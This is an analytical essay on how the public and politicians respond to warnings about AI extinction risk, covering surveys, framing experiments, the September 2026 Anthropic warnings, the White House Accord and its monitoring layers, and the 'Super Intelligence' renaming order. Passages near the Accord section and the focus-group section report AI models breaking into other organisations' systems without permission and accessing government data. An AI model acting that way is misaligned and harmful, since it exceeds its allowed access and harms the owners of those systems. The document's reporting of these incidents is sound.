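About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Respondents chose from seven ranges to estimate how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range, which the paper reports as a rise from 50 to 70. That makes the change sound larger than it was, because with ranges this wide, the median can jump by 20 points when a few people near the middle move up. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

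| Familiarity with the subject before the talk | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, probably because they had the most to learn. Kestin and Soares suggest the experts were better able to engage with counterarguments, but only two of the ten lowered their estimates. Confidence also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

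The audience had chosen to hear this talk, and 93 percent already agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. No comparison group heard a different speaker, and some people may have given the answer they thought the room expected. Listeners answered the second survey right after the event, so the results don't show how long the change lasted. The speaker was one of the paper's two authors. The question about risk set no date, so a listener could have become more worried while still thinking superintelligence was a century away.

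### Articles, wording and definitions

One experiment addressed timing indirectly. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* surveyed Americans recruited online between January and May 2026, before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. After the researchers removed people who failed a reading test, 815 remained. Most read neutral explanations, some of which described AI with human verbs such as "think" and "decide", while others avoided such language. A separate group of 97 read the "Doomsday" packet, which contained excerpts from articles on catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

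In the experiment, describing AI in human terms made almost no difference in a single sitting. Critics have long argued that such language misleads the public about what AI can do, and the experiment doesn't rule out an effect that builds up over years.

The Doomsday packet changed some views. Readers' belief that AI is good for society fell, as did their confidence that testing can make AI safe. The researchers report Bayes factors, which measure how many times likelier the results are if a text had an effect than if it had none. The factor was over 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second. Readers hardly changed their answers about AI replacing people, including whether AI would equal human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, which was the closest question to whether advanced AI is near. The combined results for these questions were seven times likelier if the packet had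 no effect than if it had one. The results on whether people would lose control of AI were inconclusive.

The readers became more negative about AI without expecting it to match professionals any sooner. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that concern and belief in short timelines can change independently, though it comes from only 97 people. The measure combined predictions with preferences, such as whether people would rather have an AI doctor, and the evidence from the predictions alone was inconclusive. The finding about safety tests is also less certain because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, so some of the change may have come from the questions.

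Much shorter texts can also affect attitudes. In May 2024, researchers asked about 3,000 Americans for their views on AI after randomly giving some of them a mock news article of around 400 words. One version covered AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the other covered its risks in the same areas. A control group read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the hopeful article improved people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40, and the worrying one lowered them by 0.80. The worrying article also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21. The hopeful article didn't reduce support for regulation.

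Bad news therefore had about twice the effect of good news, at least in these two articles. Each article combined several arguments, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They couldn't apply this test to the control group, which had no article to read, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read. An earlier experiment that used single sentences with pictures found much smaller effects. Support for developing AI was 58 percent with no message, 59 percent after a hopeful one and 55 percent after one that mentioned the end of humanity.

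The largest project on wording, FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), involved 8,255 people but aimed to help the public understand that AI can reproduce society's biases. The institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, tried comparing AI to an amplifier that turns up the volume of prejudice, to steroids and to a rigged game. Its three survey experiments, with 7,867 people, ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, so they can't show how people in 2026 respond to claims about advanced AI.

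In one of the project's smaller studies, the institute asked 250 people what AI was, and some described it as a sentient being that acts on its own. Everyone then read one of five one-sentence definitions. The two most effective, one of which said that AI lacks human awareness, made people more likely to say that AI finds patterns in data and less likely to focus on sentience. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. If a sentence can move people away from thinking of AI as a mind, a writer who begins by calling AI "a country of geniuses" may move them toward it, but nobody in the project tested that.

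### Warnings compared with a real incident

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious held "dial tests" with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the script in the first round, on 28 and 29 July, used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei to support the case for worrying about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

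The full story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face came out before the second round, which was held on 13 and 20 August. The firm replaced the three leaders' warnings, which had given the July groups only predictions, with a simple account of this real case. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

These focus groups were neither randomised nor representative of the public. Engagious does not report how many people took part, or whether any of them attended both rounds. The second script also acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have contributed to the result. A proper test would give half of one large sample the leaders'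 warnings and the other half the incident, and keep everything else the same.

The finding is still plausible, and it is consistent with the AI Impacts poll, in which expert opinion did poorly. A listener who distrusts technology executives can dismiss their predictions more easily than what their products have already done. But participants also brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so some of them may have concluded more from the incident than it proves.

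Engagious also found that participants supported six specific policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included requiring companies to report incidents and to be able to shut AI down in a crisis. Conservatives preferred these policies to "more regulation" in general. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for such rules without convincing people that superintelligence is near, or even dangerous. When the firm tested an optimistic script, participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and economic growth.

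### Why warnings of extinction might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological reasons why the public responds poorly to talk of extinction.

People avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, reminders of death make people cling to the views they already hold and play down or reject the message that reminded them. If the theory is right, a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may attract attention and then put people off.

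People also underestimate exponential growth, and experiments have found this bias even in educated people who know about it. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will be 64 times as great after two years. A reader who expects it to keep growing by the same amount as in the first four months will guess seven times. The events in *AI 2027* will seem absurdly fast to that reader.

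The third reason is that people remember information better, and take more interest in it, when they can relate it to their own lives. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, but a parent can easily imagine a child becoming too attached to a chatbot.

Psychologists have evidence for each of these tendencies in other settings, but none of the studies described here tested whether the tendencies explain reactions to messages about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their use of the theories is "inferential". Existential risk came last in their MaxDiff test, but the test does not show why.

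Reluctance to think about death can't fully explain these results, because death did not make people turn away in other cases. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill on a huge scale, did better than messages about existential risk. In the focus groups on children, people kept mentioning teenagers whose suicides had been linked in the news to chatbots. Google searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero for years, rose in August 2025 after newspapers reported one of these deaths.

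Lack of personal reference fits this evidence better, but *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion, is an apparent counterexample. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. They may be right, but they added this explanation after the fact. Researchers could easily test the idea about exponential growth by giving a random half of their readers a forecast with every doubling written out, and the other half the same forecast without the doublings. If the bias is the obstacle, the first half should find the forecast easier to believe.

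A simpler explanation may be that many people think extinction is unlikely or a long way off. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people thought AI was less likely to cause existential harm than immediate harm. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and 26 percent disagreed. The group's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a follow-up survey in which 31 percent disagreed. Of those, 36 percent said other problems mattered more (especially climate change), 23 percent didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent said AI wasn't a threat yet. People could give more than one reason.

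The last reason is about timing, and some respondents based it on their own experience. One couldn't get Apple's assistant Siri to take down a text message reliably. Another had written a paper in 1984 on the dangers of AI and had yet to see them. But the people who gave this reason were 22 percent of a group that made up 31 percent of the sample, or about 7 percent of everyone surveyed, so convincing all of them that AI was coming soon would not have changed the overall result much. Rethink Priorities noticed that many of them took "not yet dangerous" to mean "no need to prepare". It suggested explaining why preparation takes a long time, which doesn't require claiming that advanced AI is near. The answers are three years old, and someone who judged AI by Siri then may judge it differently now.

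### What the public thinks now

Polls can show what people think, but not which message, if any, led them to think it. The most direct recent evidence on whether the public expects advanced AI soon comes from *The AI expectations gap*, a report by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) that Anthropic published in October. They asked the company's staff and US adults mostly the same questions. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August. The last two rows of the table also come from that summary.

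| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
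| US economic growth in 2030 that the median person's answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The public is less sceptical than the gap between it and Anthropic's staff suggests. Two in five adults expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery within about four years, and the median adult's answers imply economic growth far above the 2 to 3 percent that has been normal in the United States. Yet people seem to expect this progress mostly outside their own jobs. They may be right, since many Anthropic employees write programs, and AI is already better at programming than at much other work. The staff may also expect more because they see newer models, or because people with high expectations of AI are more likely to join an AI company.

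People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Sacher and colleagues therefore find that the two groups differ mainly in what they expect AI to be able to do. If so, a writer who persuades the public that AI will improve faster will probably also make people more worried about jobs.

The public is already more worried than experts, even though it expects slower change. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, experts expected generative AI to assist with 80 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10 percent. But 73 percent of the experts were positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public.

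Concern grew during 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of 18 to 21 September in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Anthropic employees had posted their warnings of mass death earlier that month, but a poll can't separate their effect from that of other news. In another September poll, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. People can think AI is developing too fast without expecting AGI soon. For example, a teacher who thinks AGI is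 fifty years away can still believe that chatbots arrived in schools too quickly.

The wording of a poll also affects how divided the public looks. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. If Pew had left out the middle answer and those people had split evenly, the result would have been about 70 to 28, which looks much less lopsided than 52 to 9.

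Much less is known about how important people consider AI compared with other problems, because most of these polls ask only about AI. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, although around 60 percent of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of it. The survey is now a year and a half old, and people may rank AI higher after the events of 2026.

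Most of the worry is also about more immediate problems than superintelligence. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, conducted in late 2025, job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64 percent, followed by people becoming mentally dependent on AI, at 56 percent. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reported Pew's newest results on 9 December. More people than before worried that AI was moving too fast. Concern about AI's effects on the environment and education had also risen, mainly among young adults. Pew selects its panel members at random (Park, *Methodology*, 2026), so these results are better evidence about the whole country than those of an experiment with volunteers.

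## How governments and politicians have responded

Officials can learn from polls what voters want them to do about AI, but not whether advanced AI is near. To judge how near it is, they depend on witnesses at hearings, campaigners who request private meetings, their own advisers, scientists who write reports for governments, and company leaders who publish essays and attend lunches at the White House.

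Few people who brief politicians on advanced AI present the whole case. A senator or minister has a particular job and limited powers, so those briefing them tend to describe advanced AI as a version of a problem the official already handles, such as national security, competition with China, jobs or public safety. This makes the official more likely to act, but it can also change what the official does.

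### Fitting the case to the listener

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee with Marcus and an executive from IBM. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs, although his statement had been about extinction. Marcus told the senators that Altman had not said what he feared most. Altman then said he most feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and he asked for an agency to license the most capable models.

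Amodei told the same subcommittee in July that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. A senator can act on a warning about jobs or weapons without believing that AGI is coming. But unemployment calls for retraining or benefits, and biological attacks call for safety tests and checks on who buys dangerous materials, none of which requires anyone to stop building superintelligence.

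The same forecast can lead officials who see AI as a race to the opposite conclusion. The US government's *AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, says the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". An official who holds this view and becomes convinced that AGI is two years off has a new reason to hurry. In June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that combined competition with security. Its opening credits American leadership in AI to a refusal to burden companies with regulation, then adds that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

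### Bletchley and the report that followed

In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. The declaration gave no date for the arrival of advanced AI and required no action, which probably helps explain why so many governments could sign it.

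The governments also agreed to support a review of the science, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio. The first full edition, published in January 2025, said that AI's abilities might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years, and that there was evidence and expert support for each possibility. It also reported that experts disagreed about whether people might lose control of AI. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

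An official who reads these passages learns that experts disagree and what they disagree about, which is more than a single witness can offer. But the authors did not attach numbers to their words, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does when it uses "likely" only for a probability of at least 66 percent. Without such a rule, ministers can quote the same page to support either waiting or acting. The authors had reason to be cautious, since climate scientists can test their models against a century of measurements, while nobody has observed a superintelligence.

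The report calls the resulting difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful if they act early, but may run out of time if they wait for proof. This resembles Ord's argument about the mayor and the volcano, but the report leaves the choice to governments.

### Private briefings

In May 2025 the British campaign group ControlAI published lessons from briefing more than 70 members of the UK Parliament. It found that very few of them were up to date on AI or its risks. It said it helped to speak plainly about extinction, avoid jargon, and cite warnings from well-known scientists, such as the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

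A hundred legislators is about 7 percent of the roughly 1,450 members of the two houses. That is respectable for a small group, but it isn't evidence of which part of the briefing worked. Legislators who agree to a meeting may already be worried, and they give up little by signing a statement. ControlAI could learn more by putting legislators in a random order, briefing the first half, and comparing what both halves say and do over the next few months.

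The emphasis on eminent scientists also seems at odds with the AI Impacts poll, in which the argument from expert opinion did worst. Legislators may be more receptive to expert opinion than the public, because they can't study every subject and are used to relying on advice. A famous name gives them some protection if colleagues mock them for raising the subject.

ControlAI and Soares have also taken the case to members of Congress. In September 2025 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test the most advanced models, including for the risk that people might lose control of them. Two years earlier, Blumenthal had taken Altman's warning to be about jobs. His view had evidently changed, but in the meantime he had held several hearings, read the news and seen AI improve, so campaigners can't claim credit for the change.

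### What Vance took from a scenario

Vice President Vance is the most senior known reader of *AI 2027*. In February 2025, two months before it came out, he told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In May, Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who said he had read the scenario, answered that he didn't know. He said that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

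People who followed the exchange drew opposite conclusions. One critic of the scenario thought it had failed completely with Vance, arguing that because so much of the plot is about rivalry with China, only readers who already care about AI safety would see safety as its main subject. Another reader replied that Washington had treated every new technology as a contest with China for a decade, so it was a success that a vice president would consider a pause at all.

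The second reading has some support, since "I don't know" is a softer answer than the Paris speech would suggest. But the two occasions are hard to compare. In Paris Vance was addressing governments about policy in general, while Douthat had asked him to imagine that AI was already escaping control. His policy also changed little. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in September 2026 Vance was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

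### The warnings of September 2026

That September the case reached the top of American politics within a week. A few days before it did, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said that AI was rapidly entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. On Tuesday 8 September Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his warning. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that two of his colleagues supported him publicly that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research on how people can supervise very capable AI, wrote that human extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few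 years, and that the most senior employees tended to be the most worried.

The three made different claims, though readers could easily mistake them for the same one. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger and Marks were well placed to confirm that their colleagues believe this, but their statements were not independent evidence that it is true. Hubinger's figure also covers a longer period. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over ten years would be only about 4 percent by the end of 2030.

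Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by 10 September, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

Coxon left Anthropic after about four months, two months before he would have fully owned his shares, so it is hard to argue that he was promoting the company. He had also criticised its main justification for taking part in the race. He said Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*).

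On Saturday 12 September Amodei published his essay calling on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's abilities. According to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he also called for international cooperation and urged companies to bring in outside evaluators who would report incidents and track safety practices. He promised that Anthropic would bring in such evaluators even if nobody else did. Musk and Altman said the same day that they shared his concerns. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI had discussed pausing tests of its technology to make it safer.

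### "Hoax" and "psyop"

Trump's first reply, on the Sunday, was fairly mild. At his golf resort in Ireland, he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, but conceded that "we can put guardrails". He insisted that America was ahead of China and that whoever won in AI would win overall. He also predicted that AI would do "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, 2026, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*).

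*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes a run of posts in which Trump called fears about AI a hoax, like climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, he telephoned Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an on-stage interview in Los Angeles and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu thinks the story of an AI race suits Trump because it gives him a contest that America is winning, huge buildings to point to, a booming stock market and a class of experts to defy.

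Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, and his podcast co-hosts had suggested the week before that the alarm was a "psyop", or psychological operation. They linked it to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI. But Hubinger and Marks were openly answering Coxon, which explains the burst of posts without a secret plan. A hoax would also require the people raising the alarm to be insincere, and Coxon's loss of shares is evidence against that. In its draft prospectus for potential investors, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weaker evidence of sincerity, since companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits.

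On the Sunday, Sacks had made a better argument. He told Altman and Amodei that if the unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, they should "go ahead" and stop pretending that they needed permission. He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, because they could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. This is a fair challenge to anyone who warns of disaster and carries on. But by raising liability, Sacks in effect conceded that the models could really do such damage, since the companies would otherwise have no such claims to fear.

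Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake America. Suppose a hurried race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe whoever wins, and the risk would fall to 4 percent if both countries took more care. If America slows down alone, China still hurries, so the risk stays close to 10 percent and America loses its lead. Slowing down together could leave both better off, provided each can check what the other is doing. Johnson's objection is therefore a good argument against an American moratorium, but not against the international cooperation Amodei called for. Trump later rejected cooperation too, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October.

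### The Accord

On 29 September nearly two dozen technology leaders had lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). The same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is one page of text followed by a page of signatures.

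The companies agreed to set up four layers of control. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor would check it independently. A committee of each company's board would receive reports from all of them and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories said it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

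The Accord is voluntary, but Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts how two people involved described it. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

### What the order of events proves

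The Accord came three weeks after Coxon's post. This timing doesn't show that the warnings led to the Accord, which might have happened without them.

One way to look for influence is to compare what people had asked for with what they got.

| Request in Amodei's September essay | Response by early December |
|---|---|
| Slow the growth of AI's abilities | The Accord sets no limit on pace |
| Bring in outside evaluators | Each company is to hire an external auditor |
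| Have evaluators report incidents | Auditors report to a committee of the company's own board |
| Cooperate internationally | Trump rejected calls to work with China on safety |

Amodei's essay may have shaped the part about outside evaluators, which is similar, but audits are a standard remedy in business, and Anthropic had already promised to bring in evaluators on its own. The government did not adopt the requests that would have burdened the companies most. The Accord does not address Coxon's main complaint, that the companies were racing towards a superintelligence they couldn't control.

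Hacking incidents involving AI models may have prompted the clause on hacking, which the administration might have wanted even if it had never heard of Coxon. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Nextgov, which published Robles's report, also reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack the Education Department's website. Basu describes the Accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of safety failures so far.

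The incidents and the warnings are hard to separate, however, because each made the other more newsworthy. Similarly, in Engagious's focus groups, the story of a real attack moved people whom executives' predictions had not. The administration also had political reasons to act. A voluntary pact let Trump show he was doing something while avoiding the regulation he opposed, which he could have wanted whether or not the fears persuaded him. His public statements give no sign that they did. As the warnings spread, he went from saying "exaggerated" to saying "hoax".

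Better evidence may come out later. If officials had drafted the four layers in August, the September warnings can at most have sped up their work. The case for Amodei's influence would be much stronger if the first draft dates from the week after his essay and people who worked on it remember having the essay in front of them.

### The December deadlines

The administration's AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it met the companies again, with SpaceX now representing Musk's AI business, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They set dates for four goals of what Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called a "nonbinding accord". The deadline for hiring external auditors is 31 December,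 and standards of control and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

These deadlines give the Accord some substance, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But the Accord is still not strict, since each company hires the auditor who will judge it and the government has created no penalty for missing a date. The auditors are also due to start before the standards are ready, so at first they will have no common measure, and their reports on different companies may not be comparable.

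### China and Britain

Vance's doubt about a pause depended on what China would do. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, the idea Good proposed in 1965, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

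Party officials read Qiushi to learn what the leadership wants them to think about, so the essay matters more than an academic article would, though it is not policy. The argument also serves China's interests, because a country with fewer advanced chips has less to lose from an agreement to slow down. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster legislation on AI and safety standards covering a system's whole life. Such rules would show some seriousness about safety, but China could adopt them and still build AI as quickly as possible.

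Even so, the essay weakens the claim that China would never consider restraint. American officials can't treat it as a promise, but they could test China's willingness by proposing a small measure that both sides can verify, such as notifying each other when a model escapes its test environment. If China refused, Johnson's objection would be stronger.

In 2023 the British government adopted the campaigners' language more fully than any other, but it has since moved partly away from it. After Bletchley, Sunak's government set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In 2024 the Labour Party won an election after promising binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In February 2025 the new government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons. By December 2025,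 when the parliamentarians made their appeal, ministers had not introduced a bill to regulate the companies.

Although the government had dropped the word, the institute kept doing much of the same work, including testing models for dangerous abilities such as those that might let an AI escape control. In the United States, Trump came closer to keeping the word while dropping much of the work.

### The word and the argument

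On the day of the Accord, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order for the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". He has since called people who keep using the old term "the enemy". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the official explanation that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence and increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), saw the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology while others were calling for limits on it.

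The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Systems that meet this definition, such as programs that suggest films, have existed for decades. The new name therefore does not indicate that the president now agrees with Coxon about what the companies are building, and the order contains no prediction of when AI will surpass people.

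Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. That could change, because Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. Inside the Suits calculates in *The government stops saying AI* (2026) that the proposal was due on 28 November.

Agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. Giella found that the State Department presents one project as its main effort on Super Intelligence but uses "AI" four times further down the same page. When the Energy Department announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", six of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names.

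The bigger problem with the new name may be for people who need "superintelligence" in its old meaning. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders described AI as a national emergency and urged Congress to outlaw superintelligence and to halt work on advanced AI for the time being. In the technical sense, superintelligence doesn't yet exist, but under the government's usage his ban would include spam filters. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that people could hardly keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. A federal employee who followed the order would have no separate word for that kind of system.

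Officials who use the vocabulary therefore don't necessarily accept the argument, and they can also accept some of the argument without using the vocabulary. The Accord commits companies to checking whether their models are aligned and to stopping them from hacking other systems, which makes sense only if models sometimes do what their makers did not intend. The administration has accepted this part of the case, which concerns things that have already happened, but not the forecast that far more capable systems are close or the conclusion that companies should slow down. On 4 December Trump came a little nearer to accepting the rest, joking that the technology "might be too super" and that people had to be "a little bit careful with that".

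Other American politicians have refused the new name for different reasons. Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a leading model that has reached superintelligence in the technical sense or is close to it. If it does, Congress will still be able to write laws that apply to such models but not to simpler software such as spam filters.
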